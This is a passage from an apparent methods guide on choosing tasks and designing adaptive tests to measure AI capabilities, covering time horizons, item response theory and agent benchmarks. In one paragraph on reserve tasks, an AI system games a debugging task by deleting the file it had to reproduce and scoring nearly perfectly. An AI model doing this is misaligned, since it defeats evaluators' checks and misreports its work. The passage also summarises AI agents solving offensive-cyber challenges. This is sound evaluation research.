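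Tasks that take humans 2, 4, 8, 16 and 30 minutes have about the same average difficulty for AI systems, so an evaluator testing a small model shouldn't expect its pass rate to fall steadily across them. They are all well matched to a model at that level and poorly matched to one that is much weaker or stronger. To get increasingly difficult tasks within this range, the evaluator should choose them by how earlier systems did on them. The evaluator should use human time only outside this range, where lengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours give roughly equal steps in difficulty.

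Frontier systems are well past the flat stretch, but there could be another one ahead. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the straight line has no reason to continue beyond 30 hours. A 100-hour task may involve more of the same kind of work and be little harder than a 30-hour one, or it may require planning that current systems can't do. Evaluators won't know which until systems have attempted many such tasks.

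This problem affects the new model's ability estimates less than its horizon estimates. After rescaling, the ability estimates match METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than the new model's own horizons do. METR's numbers therefore seem to work well as a scale of ability, even where converting them to minutes is misleading.

Human time predicts AI success less well in some other fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite work by METR that found little correlation between the two on video understanding, and a study by Mertens and colleagues that found a similar result across a broad range of economically useful tasks.

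Human working time is a better measure of difficulty for mathematical puzzles. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, fitted METR's curve to AI results on 50 problems from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require both mathematics and programming. They measured each problem's length as the geometric mean of the five fastest human times. Success fell as problems got longer, but Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of only 3.4 hours, compared with 12 hours on METR's suite. Part of the gap may arise because the five fastest solvers on a public website are probably much quicker than METR's contractors. An evaluator can't take a horizon from one field and use it to pick tasks in another. The set also has few problems hard enough to test the strongest models, with only three or four longer than those models' horizons.

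Holmes and Schmitt also measured how much text the models generated per correct answer, including text from failed attempts. On problems that GPT-5.4 solved at least half the time, a tenfold increase in human time increased this amount only about 4.4-fold. Long tasks of this kind may therefore provide more information for the amount of text generated than their human times suggest.

### Other ways to judge difficulty in advance

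The most direct alternative is to estimate difficulty from the results of earlier systems. Truong and colleagues did this with the answers of 183 language models, then used the difficulties to choose questions for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which was not one of the 183. Over the first 200 questions, their estimate of its ability was much more accurate than with random questions.

At the frontier, this approach has a serious weakness. If every earlier system has failed a task, their results don't show how hard it is. Opus 4.5 failed every run on three of METR's public tasks, so an evaluator using only these results would have put all three in the same group. METR reports that its successor, Opus 4.6, passed 0% of its runs on the first, 83% on the second and 100% on the third.

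Predicting difficulty from a task's text would avoid this, since no person or AI system would have to attempt the task first. There is little evidence that this works. The nearest example is *WeirdML Time Horizons*, in which a language model estimated how long a typical AI researcher would need for a set of machine-learning tasks without AI help. A single curve fitted the results well for models from June 2023 to February 2026. That is encouraging, but the curve would fit just as well if every estimate were three times too long. METR's human experts are often wrong by a factor of two or more when they estimate how long tasks take, and a language model may do no better.

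Another proposal is to measure difficulty by the combined cost of human and AI labour. Few programmers now want to spend weeks on a job without AI tools, so measuring the time of unaided people may soon become impractical. If cost were the measure, people could use AI as they normally do, and the evaluator would add the price of the computing to their pay. Cost also accounts for skill, because an expert's hour is more expensive than a beginner's, and it still works when several people share a task. But AI labour of a given quality keeps getting cheaper, so the same task would seem to become easier every year, and evaluators would have to keep a separate set of costs for each period. Money can also be a poor guide to difficulty. In OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark of real freelance programming jobs, the amounts clients paid were not closely related to how hard the jobs were for AI systems.

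Evaluators could also estimate difficulty from several features of a task. A two-hour job with clear instructions and automatic scoring is probably easier for an AI system than a two-hour job with a vague goal, and METR found that agents performed worse on messier tasks. METR rates each task on sixteen kinds of messiness, but Tadepalli notes that the average task has only 3.2 of them and none has more than eight. Evaluators therefore can't use the suite to measure how much harder a very messy task would be. Each added feature also requires tasks that vary in it, and 79 task families are too few to support many features. A list of features is also harder to interpret than a number of hours.

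Nguyen and Fithian's model estimates a task's difficulty from its human time, its family and the results of earlier systems. If no system has attempted the task, the model starts with the difficulty that human time predicts. It then adjusts the estimate after each pass or fail, and human time has little effect once many systems of different abilities have attempted the task.

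## Covering a range of difficulty when ability is unknown

The most informative task is one that the system passes about half the time. Even when an evaluator knows how hard each task is, finding that task requires knowing the system's ability, which is what the test is meant to measure. *Design Issues for Generalized Linear Models* (Khuri, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2006) calls this the "design dependence problem" and reviews ways to deal with it. The evaluator can design the test for a best guess at the ability, look for a test that does well on average over a range of guesses, or test in stages and revise the guess after each one.

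### Local and overall information

Suppose a new system's ability is equally likely to be +3 or −3, and the evaluator can run only one trial. The two available tasks have difficulties of 0 and +3, and both have a discrimination of 1. If the ability is +3, the harder task is an even match and gives 5.5 times as much Fisher information as the easier one, but the evaluator doesn't know the ability in advance.

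Expected information in bits takes both possibilities into account. One bit is the amount of information that settles a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. The uncertainty of a pass-or-fail result with probability p, called its entropy, is

H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Some of this uncertainty is luck, which would remain even if the evaluator knew the ability exactly. Subtracting it leaves the information that the result is expected to give about ability:

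information = H(average P) − average of H(P)

Both averages are over the possible abilities. For the two tasks, this gives:

| | Difficulty 0 | Difficulty +3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing if ability is +3 | 95% | 50% |
| Chance of passing if ability is −3 | 5% | 0.2% |
| Entropy of the result | 1.00 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Average entropy due to luck | 0.28 bits | 0.51 bits |
| Expected information | 0.72 bits | 0.30 bits |

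A pass on the easier task raises the probability that the system is the strong one from 50% to 95%, and a failure lowers it to 5%. A pass on the harder task is almost conclusive but happens only a quarter of the time, and a failure still leaves a one in three chance that the system is strong. Three trials at difficulty +3 would give 0.69 bits in total, slightly less than a single trial at difficulty 0.

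Fisher information measures how well a trial separates one ability from others very close to it. That is the right measure once the evaluator knows roughly where the system's ability lies. Before then, the evaluator more urgently needs to find out which part of the scale to look at, and a task in the middle of the scale is better for that.

### Designing for a range of guesses

With more than one trial, the evaluator can use tasks of varying difficulty. Suppose the budget covers 30 runs, all on tasks with a discrimination of 1, and the best guess is that the system's ability is 0. The table gives the standard error of the ability estimate for two designs.

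| True ability | All 30 runs at difficulty 0 | Ten runs each at −3, 0 and +3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| 1.5 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| 4.5 | 1.75 | 0.79 |

The concentrated design is clearly better if the guess is right, but the spread design gives nearly the same precision for any ability between −3 and +3. A system with an ability of 4.5 that faced 30 tasks of difficulty 0 would have a 72% chance of passing them all, which would leave the evaluator with no upper limit on its ability.

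Giving tasks of a single difficulty is still the best choice when the evaluator is moderately unsure of the system's ability. If the evaluator's guesses about the ability follow a bell curve and the aim is to maximize the average logarithm of the information, this holds until the standard deviation of the guesses reaches about 1.7 units. At that point, the evaluator would think there is a two-in-three chance that the system passes the chosen task between 15% and 85% of the time.

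Beyond that point, the best design uses several levels of difficulty. *On the number of support points of maximin and Bayesian optimal designs* (Braess and Dette, 2007) proves for a broad class of models that the number of levels grows without limit as the range of possible values widens. One example is a decay curve with a single unknown rate. If the experimenter knew the rate, one measuring point would be enough. When the rate could be anywhere from 1 to 10, the best design needs two points, and when the range is 1 to 200, it needs six.

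These six-point designs are "maximin" designs, which make the worst case as good as possible. Atkinson and Woods (2015), in *Designs for Generalized Linear Models*, warn that such designs can concentrate on extreme, very unlikely values. They also describe a simpler method that draws a sample of plausible values, finds the best design for each, and groups the resulting test points into clusters. When ability is the only unknown, this method spreads the tasks' difficulties in roughly the same pattern as the sampled abilities.

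How much a better design helps depends on the case. In *On the robustness of locally D-optimal designs under parameter uncertainty*, Idais (2026) compared best-guess designs with designs averaged over a range of guesses, for a logistic curve whose position and slope were both unknown. When the guesses were tightly grouped, the best-guess design was over 99.99% as efficient as the averaged one. When they were widely scattered, the averaged design needed three levels instead of two, but the best-guess design was still 93% to 94% as efficient. The loss was probably this small because the test points had to lie within a fixed interval, which limited how far off the best-guess design could be. An evaluator whose tasks take anywhere from a minute to a month doesn't have this limit, so a best-guess design could lose more.

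### Testing in stages

Testing in stages can recover most of the precision that the evaluator loses by not knowing the ability. Suppose the evaluator uses nine of the 30 runs for a first stage, with three at each of the difficulties −3, 0 and +3. This stage estimates the ability with a standard error of about one unit, and the other 21 runs go to tasks at the estimated level. If the estimate is off by one unit, the final standard error is about 0.45, compared with 0.58 for spreading all 30 runs evenly and 0.37 for an evaluator who knew the ability from the start.

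A first stage can also fail to locate the system's ability. If its true ability is 3, it will pass all nine runs about 11% of the time, and the evaluator will then need harder tasks to continue.

The same approach works for contests, where the best pairings depend on strengths that nobody knows yet. Kahle, Röttger and Schwabe (2019), in *The semi-algebraic geometry of optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model*, suggest running a small screening experiment to estimate strengths roughly before planning the main one. In their example with four players, every pair should play the same number of games if all four are equally strong. As the gaps between the players grow, this equal split eventually requires twice as many games as the best plan, in which only three of the six pairs meet.

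Khuri and colleagues note that testing in stages is practical only when results come back quickly. Stages may also be impractical if an evaluator has booked human experts for a particular week or promised every system the same tasks. The most adaptive approach, choosing each task after seeing the result of the last, needs a task bank and its own methods.

### When the slope is also unknown

The discussion so far has assumed that the evaluator knows how steeply success falls as tasks get harder. In METR's time horizon method, each system has its own slope, so the test has to measure the slope as well as the ability. Trials at a single difficulty can't do this, because they give only one pass rate, and curves of any steepness can fit it.

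The usual solution is a D-optimal design, which maximizes the determinant (hence "D") of the information matrix. This matrix is a table of the information about each unknown and how the unknowns are linked. With two unknowns, maximizing the determinant makes their joint confidence region as small as possible.

Suppose half the runs go to tasks easier than an even match and half to tasks that are equally far above it, at a distance of c/a units, where a is the slope. Information about the ability is proportional to P(1 − P), which falls as c grows. Information about the slope is proportional to c² × P(1 − P), because tasks that are further apart show the steepness better. Maximizing the product of the two means maximizing

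c × P(1 − P), where P = 1 / (1 + exp(−c))

The maximum is at c = 1.54. Atkinson and Woods show that the D-optimal design therefore splits the runs equally between tasks the system passes about 82% of the time and tasks it passes about 18% of the time.

If the evaluator only wants to estimate ability, this split is less efficient than testing at 50%. Each split run gives 58% as much information about ability, so it takes 52 of them to match 30 runs at 50%. The split is better when the evaluator needs another part of the curve, such as the 80% time horizon or the chance of success on a much harder task. An evaluator who tests only at 50%, and assumes a slope of 1 when it is really 0.5, will overestimate the difficulty of the tasks that the system passes 80% of the time by 1.4 units. More runs at 50% won't correct this error. With 30 split runs and a true slope of 1, the estimate of that 80%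 point has a standard error of 0.64 units.

The D-optimal design still depends on good guesses of the ability and slope. When the slope is 1, the design keeps 86% of its efficiency if the evaluator misjudges the ability by one unit, but only 28% if the error is three units. Atkinson and Woods calculated that tasks spaced for a slope of 0.5 are only 5.7% efficient if the true slope is 2, compared with 41.5% for tasks spaced for a slope of 2 when the true slope is 0.5. At 5.7% efficiency, 30 runs give about as much information as two optimally placed ones, because the system passes nearly all the easier tasks and fails nearly all the harder ones. An evaluator who is unsure of the slope should therefore put the two groups of tasks closer together.

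Testing at only two levels of difficulty also can't show whether the curve has the right shape, and the shape strongly affected METR's estimates for Opus 4.6. A sensible compromise is to put a third of the runs at each of the two D-optimal levels and the remaining third at an even match. This is 91% as efficient as the D-optimal design and needs only 42 runs to estimate ability as precisely as 30 even matches would. It would also show if the middle of the curve were inconsistent with its ends.

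### A contest that was too easy

Organizers of a live contest can't test in stages, because all the teams receive the challenges at once. In March 2025, Palisade Research, which studies the hacking abilities of AI systems, entered AI agents in two such contests, described in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025). In both, teams had to find hidden pieces of text, called flags, by exploiting deliberate weaknesses in software.

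Palisade organized the first contest, AI vs. Humans, with the hacking platform Hack The Box. The contest had 20 challenges, in cryptography and in working out what a compiled program does. Palisade chose their difficulty by trying one of its own agents on similar, older challenges, aiming for a success rate of about 50%. Four of the seven AI agents in the contest solved 19 challenges, a fifth solved 18, and the other two, including the agent Palisade had used to set the difficulty, solved 14 each.

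The best agent, CAI, came 20th, in the top 5% of the 403 registered teams and the top 13% of the 158 teams that solved at least one challenge. The four agents that solved 19 challenges ranked between 20th and 33rd, separated only by speed. If the challenges were all equally difficult, with a discrimination of 1, a score of 19 would place an agent's ability 2.9 units above their difficulty, and a score of 18 would place it 2.2 units above.

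The target of 50% was sound, but Palisade based it on an agent that was one of the two weakest in the contest. Much of an agent's ability comes from the software around the model, and CAI's developers had spent about 500 hours on theirs. Time alone doesn't explain the gap, because Claude Code, an off-the-shelf coding agent given instructions written for such contests, also solved 19 challenges. An evaluator's range of guesses should therefore allow for better software as well as better models.

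The second contest, Hack The Box's annual Cyber Apocalypse competition, had 62 challenges. CAI solved 20 of them and came 859th, around the top 10% of the 8,129 registered human teams, or the top 21% of the 3,994 that solved at least one challenge. Because the AI agents left far more challenges unsolved than in the first contest, Petrov and Volkov could also estimate a 50% time horizon, which was about one hour of work for a median participant. They timed people from first opening a challenge to submitting the flag.

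Palisade's own three agents solved only five, three and two challenges. About two thirds of the challenges required agents to interact with other machines, and Palisade had not designed its software for that. The agents' low scores are therefore weak evidence of what the models can do.

A later Hack The Box event, NeuroGrid, deliberately covered a range, with 36 challenges at four levels of difficulty. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, about 73% of the AI teams completed at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams. The AI teams' advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams. (People supervised the AI agents, so this was not a test of AI systems working alone.)

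### A test that was too hard, then too easy

RAND, an American research organization, had the opposite problem. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports its randomized trial with 157 people, half of whom could use AI chatbots. Participants attempted three chains of challenges, each representing a complete cyberattack. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds, though the trial's estimates were generally not statistically significant.

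When almost everyone fails, a trial can't show whether AI helps. Suppose AI access adds one unit of ability, and 78 people attempt a task with AI and 78 without. On a well-matched task, AI might raise the success rate from 38% to 62%. The standard error of the difference would be about 8 points, so the gain would be easy to see. On a task four units too hard for people without AI, the same help would raise the success rate from 1.8% to 4.7%, with a standard error of about 3 points. The evaluator would probably conclude that the effect was not significant, even though AI added just as much ability.

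Easier tasks would have avoided this problem. Recording partial results can also avoid it. Each of RAND's attack chains was a series of questions, and novices gained most from AI on the first few, which completion rates alone would not have shown. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends building such checkpoints into tasks. It also suggests including some tasks below the danger threshold, so that evaluators can see a system approaching it.

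RAND then gave the same challenges to newer AI agents. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (June 2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, solved every challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The people in the first study had been given eight hours. The researchers wrote simple instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking, and intervened only when a process got stuck.

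These challenges were too hard to measure how much 2025 chatbots helped people, and too easy to measure how capable the 2026 agents were. The two studies aren't fully comparable, since people did most of the work in the first and the agents did nearly all of it in the second. In one trial, a model also used progress that a different model had already made on the target system, so that trial did not start from the same point as the others. Evaluators can prevent this by resetting the system before every run.

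### Keeping harder tasks in reserve

The results from Palisade and RAND suggest that an evaluator should include some tasks that the strongest plausible system would pass about half the time, not only tasks matched to the most likely system. If the guesses about ability have a standard deviation of 1.5 units, a system two standard deviations above the best guess is three units stronger than expected. A system at the expected level would pass tasks matched to that stronger system only about 5% of the time.

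Tasks far from the guessed ability add little information if the guess is right, but including a few of them loses little precision. Suppose the evaluator guesses an ability of 0 and moves six of 30 runs from difficulty 0 to +3. The standard error rises from 0.37 to 0.40 if the ability is 0, but falls from 0.86 to 0.62 if the ability is 3 and from 1.75 to 0.93 if it is 4.5.

The cost in money is higher, because the system would fail most of these runs and failures cost more. At the average prices that Li and colleagues reported for GPT-6 Astra's successes and failures, 30 runs on even matches would cost about $11,500. Moving six of them to the harder tasks would raise the total to about $13,000 if the system were at the expected level.

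An evaluator can avoid most of this extra cost by running the reserve tasks only if the system passes nearly all of the others. Organizers of a live contest can't do this, so they have to include the harder challenges from the start. When a single success would matter, as with a dangerous cyberattack, running a few reserve tasks is worthwhile regardless of the other results, because a system that fails some moderate tasks may still pass a supposedly harder one.

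Most of the effort goes into building the tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn estimated 30 hours per task for theirs. At that rate, six reserve tasks would take 180 hours, and the evaluator might never use them. But unused tasks are less likely to leak, and they could become the main tasks for the next generation of systems. Gekker and colleagues advise evaluators to estimate, before building a set of tasks, how long it will stay useful. They also warn that neither a few good tasks nor a large number of poor ones are informative, so the reserve shouldn't take effort that the main tasks need.

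A reserve of harder tasks is especially expensive when the success rate falls slowly with difficulty, as it does in METR's suite. With the slope METR fitted for Opus 4.6, the pass rate would fall to 20% on tasks that take people about ten times as long as the system's 50% horizon, or 120 hours for a horizon of 12 hours.

Some ways of making a task harder take less work. Gekker and colleagues suggest limiting the time or the number of attempts, or adding misleading details such as variable names that refer to the wrong cryptographic standard. But a task may be easier than it looks. Some cryptography challenges take people a long time only because a computer has to try a huge number of keys, which requires little skill. An AI system may also find a shortcut. In one debugging task that Gekker and colleagues describe, the system had to reproduce the content of a file, but it deleted the file,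 produced nothing and got a nearly perfect score. Before relying on a reserve task, the evaluator should therefore look for easier ways to pass it and read the record of any successful run.

Harder puzzles may not be enough to test the strongest agents. Sperisen and colleagues argue that capture-the-flag contests are close to saturation, and recommend tests with defenders who can detect and respond to attacks. Such tests cost more to build and run, and their difficulty depends on the defenders' skill.

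## Choosing the next task from the results so far

Testing in two stages gives the evaluator one chance to correct a wrong guess about ability. An adaptive test gives more chances by using each result to help choose the next task. The GRE and GMAT, admission tests for American graduate and business schools, are examples.

### The loop

An adaptive test requires a task bank and a starting guess. The task bank is a stock of tasks whose difficulty and discrimination the evaluator has already estimated, usually from the results of earlier systems. The starting guess assigns a probability to each possible ability before the first trial. The evaluator then uses a selection rule to choose a task, runs it, and updates the probabilities based on the result. This repeats until a stopping rule ends the test, for example when the standard error of the ability estimate falls below a set value or the budget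 runs out.

The update is Bayes' rule. For each ability level θ,

new probability of θ = (old probability of θ × chance of the observed result at θ) / total

The total is the sum of these products over all levels, so dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 100%. The chance of the observed result is P from the item response curve after a pass, and 1 − P after a failure.

The most common selection rule picks the task with the most Fisher information at the current best estimate of the system's ability. That estimate can be badly wrong early in the test. If the evaluator has no starting guess and the system passes the first task, the best-fitting ability is infinitely high, so the rule next picks the hardest task in the bank.

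Picking the task with the largest expected information in bits is safer, because it accounts for every ability level that is still plausible. This takes more computation, but very little compared with an agent run. Once the probabilities have gathered around one level, both rules lead to much the same tasks. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (Johnson and Helm, 2026) compromises between them by averaging the Fisher information over the current probabilities.

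### Four trials by hand

Suppose a system's ability is equally likely to be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. The bank has five tasks, with difficulties of −1, 0, 0.5, 1 and 2, and all have a discrimination of 2. The evaluator can run at most four trials, each on a different task. The task at difficulty 0 has the highest expected information, 0.54 bits, so the evaluator runs it first.

The system passes the task. The chance of passing it is 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98% at the five ability levels. Multiplying each by the starting probability of 20% gives 0.4%, 2.4%, 10%, 17.6% and 19.6%, which add up to 50%. Dividing each product by 50% gives the second row of the table.

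| Result so far | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Next task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | Difficulty 0 (0.54 bits) |
| Pass at 0 | 1% | 5% | 20% | 35% | 39% | Difficulty 1 (0.32 bits) |
| Fail at 1 | 2% | 10% | 39% | 39% | 10% | Difficulty 0.5 (0.29 bits) |
| Pass at 0.5 | <1% | 1% | 21% | 58% | 20% | Difficulty 2 (0.13 bits) |
| Fail at 2 | <1% | 1% | 25% | 61% | 12% | Test ends |

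The two selection rules can disagree at the second trial. The most likely ability at that point is 2, so maximizing Fisher information there would select the task at difficulty 2. That task has an expected information of only 0.19 bits, compared with 0.32 for the task at difficulty 1. (Using the average ability, which is about 1.1, would avoid the mistake.)

By the fourth trial, the bank is running out of suitable tasks. An unused task at difficulty 1 would give 0.20 bits of information, but only the tasks at −1 and 2 are left.

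### Savings on short questions

Most of the evidence comes from short questions, because researchers can replay an adaptive test using answers that models have already given. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested a method called ATLAS using the public results of more than 3,000 language models on five sets of questions. They estimated the questions' difficulty, discrimination and guessing parameters from 90% of the models and ran ATLAS on the rest. ATLAS starts with the question whose difficulty is closest to 0, then picks each later question at random from the five with the most Fisher information. It stops when the standard error reaches a target, but never before 30 questions.

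On HellaSwag, which has 5,600 questions, ATLAS needed an average of 41 to reach a target standard error of 0.1. Its ability estimates differed from those based on the full set by 0.157 on average, compared with 0.240 for 100 random questions. With a standard error of 0.1, however, the average error should be only about 0.08. One likely reason for the gap is that its selection rule favours questions with high estimated discrimination, and some of those estimates are too high by chance.

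The advantage is also smaller if the evaluator wants to predict the percentage of correct answers. On HellaSwag, the prediction was off by 2.0 percentage points with ATLAS and 2.4 with 100 random questions. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, ATLAS did slightly worse than 100 random questions (2.3 points against 2.1), though it used only 48 questions.

Savings expressed as a share of the question bank can mislead because they depend on the bank's size. Zheng and colleagues tested 38 language models with an average of about 37 medical questions each, or 1.3% of their bank, and the ability estimates correlated at 0.988 with those from the full bank. Their target standard error of 0.3 requires total information of 11, of which the starting guess supplies 1. About 40 well-matched questions with a discrimination of 1 would supply the rest, whether the bank held 3,000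 or 30,000 questions.

Hofmann and colleagues measured how much of the benefit of adaptive testing comes from choosing the questions and how much from scoring the answers on an ability scale. Their method, Fluid Benchmarking, estimates the questions' parameters from the results of 102 language models. They applied it to saved versions of six other models from different points in training, and used the scores to predict each version's rank on a second benchmark of the same skill. With ten questions per benchmark, the predictions were off by an average of 20.0 places using the pass rate on random questions, 14.1 using ability estimated from random questions, and 10.1 using the adaptive test. The change in scoring therefore accounts for more than half of the improvement. With 500 questions, adaptive selection made almost no difference to these predictions, but it still gave much steadier scores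 from one saved version to the next.

The number of questions needed to reach a given precision also varied during one model's training, from about 20 early on to more than 80 midway through. A fixed-length test would have been too long early on or too short midway through.

Adaptive selection doesn't always beat random selection. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied Fluid Benchmarking to six safety benchmarks, where "ability" means a tendency to respond safely. They had results from 29 to 82 models per benchmark and repeatedly held out ten to be ranked. On AIR-Bench 2024, six adaptively chosen questions out of 5,694 gave a rank correlation of 0.91 with the full benchmark, compared with 0.73 for six random ones. With 38 questions, the correlation was 0.94 for adaptive selection and 0.93 for random selection.

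On HarmBench, random selection did as well as the adaptive test. On SafetyBench, random selection did much better, reaching a correlation of 0.90 with about 556 questions, while the adaptive test had reached only 0.82 after 3,000. SafetyBench has 11,435 questions, but only 19 models were available to calibrate them in each round, so many of the discrimination estimates were probably poor.

Adaptive tests also work with scores between 0 and 1, such as ratings of a summary. Balkır and colleagues tested this on nine combinations of dataset and scoring method, with 21 models. In each round they ranked four held-out models with about 22 questions per model. The adaptive test put about 88% of pairs in the right order, compared with 81% for random questions and 86% for a fixed set of questions that separate models well. Among pairs ranked with at least 95% confidence, 99% were in the right order.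 But the test reported 51% of pairs as ties, compared with 26% in the full results, so the high accuracy came partly from leaving close cases unranked.

### How much an agent test can save

Agent suites are much smaller. The eight that Ndzomga studied have between 45 and 307 tasks, with results from 13 to 101 agents.

The size of the task bank limits how many runs the evaluator can save. Suppose a bank has 40 tasks spread evenly between difficulties of −3 and +3, and the system's ability is 0. If every task has a discrimination of 1, the 20 tasks closest to the system's ability give as much information as 28 random ones. If the discrimination is 2, they give the same information as 36 random ones. The evaluator can save up to about half the runs, far less than the 99% possible with thousands of questions.

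Results from real agents are consistent with this. Johnson and Helm replayed the results of 107 systems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from real software projects, and 65 systems on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. They predicted each system's full score with a two-parameter model fitted only to systems built on other families of language models. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

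| Tasks run | SWE-bench Verified, random | SWE-bench Verified, adaptive | Terminal-Bench 2.0, random | Terminal-Bench 2.0, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.7 | 8.0 | 13.7 | 11.2 |
| 5 | 8.8 | 6.2 | 9.7 | 6.7 |
| 20 | 4.8 | 3.4 | 5.2 | 3.9 |

If the error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, 20 adaptive tasks give about as precise an estimate as 35 to 40 random ones. GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $397 per task on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, so at that price adaptive testing would save roughly $6,000 to $8,000 per system.

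Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, found a similar advantage in 166 agent runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Ability estimates from ten adaptively chosen tasks correlated at 0.94 with those from the full set, compared with 0.88 for ten random tasks. With 25 tasks, the correlations were 0.98 and 0.95.

The raw pass rate from an adaptive test is not a usable score. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the pass rate on 20 adaptively chosen tasks differed from the score on the full benchmark by 13.2 points on average, compared with 7.3 points for 20 random tasks. The adaptive test steers every system towards tasks it passes about half the time, so strong and weak systems get similar pass rates.

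A good starting guess of an agent's ability can replace some of the first trials. An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) estimated separate abilities for the model and the scaffold, then added them to predict the ability of a new combination. For 30 held-out combinations on SWE-bench Verified, the prediction was off by 0.79 units on average before any runs. Testing on randomly chosen tasks took about ten tasks to match that accuracy, and after about 40 tasks the starting guess no longer mattered. The method works only if both the model and the scaffold have been tested before. For a new frontier model, the evaluator should use a much wider starting guess, because a confident wrong one would take many trials to correct.

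The record of a run can also provide information beyond pass or fail. Johnson and Helm had a language model summarize what each agent did, then compared the summaries with those of earlier systems. With one random task on SWE-bench Verified, this reduced the average error from 12.7 to 8.1 points. With 20 tasks, it reduced the error only from 4.8 to 4.3.

These agent studies all had results from dozens of earlier systems, and most used public leaderboards, where other people had already paid for the runs. A private test of dangerous capabilities may have results from only five or ten. Balkır and colleagues calculate that their calibration breaks even after about 70 model evaluations on a dataset, and few agent suites will ever be used that many times. It breaks even sooner if the evaluator had to run the earlier systems on every task anyway.

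### Calibrating a small bank

With few earlier systems, a task's difficulty is easier to estimate than its discrimination. Suppose ten systems have each attempted a task once, five with ability 1.5 units above its difficulty and five with ability 1.5 units below, and the true discrimination is 1. The standard error of the difficulty estimate is then about 0.8 units. Such errors largely cancel out over many tasks, so in a test of 20 well-matched tasks they would raise the standard error of the ability estimate for the system being tested only from 0.45 to about 0.48.

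Estimating discrimination is a bigger problem. In the same example, there is a 13% chance that all five stronger systems pass and all five weaker ones fail, which makes the best-fitting discrimination infinite. In a bank of 40 such tasks, about five would separate the two groups perfectly by luck, and a rule that maximizes Fisher information would choose them first. The evaluator would get five ordinary tasks and a standard error that is far too small.

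The usual remedy is a prior, an assumption about which values are plausible before seeing the data. Spagliardi and colleagues assume that the logarithm of discrimination follows a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of tasks should have a discrimination between 0.4 and 2.7. With this prior, the estimate for the lucky tasks in the example falls from infinity to about 2.5. Halving the standard deviation lowers it to 1.6, which still overstates the information by a factor of 2.7. The prior should be tighter when there are results from fewer earlier systems.

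The tightest possible prior on discrimination makes it the same for every task, as in the Rasch model. Bulut found that this makes little difference when ranking agents, since the Rasch and two-parameter models gave ability estimates that correlated at 0.995 even though the tasks' estimated discriminations varied. But *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* found that 50 tasks chosen with the Rasch model predicted the full pass rate less accurately than 50 random tasks.

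Bulut also cites a warning by Jiang and colleagues that 30 test-takers are too few to estimate the parameters of individual tasks well. They recommend simulating results from the fitted model, fitting the model again to those results, and checking how close the new estimates come to the original ones. Any evaluator can run this check with little effort.

Earlier results can't show which tasks are harder among those that no system has solved, such as the 27 in Bulut's data on SWE-bench Verified. Hofmann and colleagues point out that an adaptive test of a system stronger than its predecessors will quickly reach such tasks, and then has no basis for choosing among them. The time humans take on each task can help, as can the task's own materials. Ge and colleagues predicted difficulty from the problem statement, the reference solution, the tests and the surrounding code. On a benchmark with no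 earlier results, their best method gave a randomly chosen success a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure about 70% to 74% of the time, compared with 91% when the difficulties were known. That is good enough for a first guess, which the evaluator can revise as results come in.

### Testing in blocks

Choosing one task at a time is slow when each run takes hours. If runs last ten hours and the budget covers 24, a fully adaptive test takes ten days. Splitting the tasks into three blocks of eight and running each block's tasks in parallel takes 30 hours. Examiners call this multistage testing. The evaluator updates the probabilities only between blocks, which loses some precision, but most of the benefit of adapting comes from the first few updates.

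As in a two-stage test, the first block should cover a wide range of difficulty. Within a block, the evaluator should add tasks one at a time, taking into account the information expected from those already chosen, because ranking tasks separately and taking the top eight tends to select near-duplicates.

Updating the ability estimate after the whole block of runs finishes, rather than after each run, keeps the estimate from starting too high. Agents that get stuck often continue until the time limit, so the first results to arrive include too many passes.

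*SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models with two scaffolds, in blocks, on finding and repairing security flaws in software. After each block, SecProbe refits a two-parameter model to all the results and looks for difficulty levels where there are many agents but little information. If the task bank has no suitable task, a team of AI agents writes a new one by building a small software project and planting flaws in it. SecProbe needed 244 tasks to estimate the agents' abilities about as well as 328 random tasks did, a reduction of 26%. The reduction was probably modest partly because SecProbe had to calibrate the tasks during the test. A newly written task also has no earlier results, so its first results provide as much information about the task as about the agents.

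### Comparing systems that took different tasks

An adaptive test can look unfair because it gives stronger systems harder tasks. Two systems can each pass about half their tasks, yet the evaluator reports that one is far more capable. Developers may reasonably ask why their systems didn't take the same test.

The standard reply is that the common scale corrects for difficulty, so evaluators can compare systems' abilities even if the systems share no tasks. Zheng and colleagues give this as the theoretical basis of adaptive testing.

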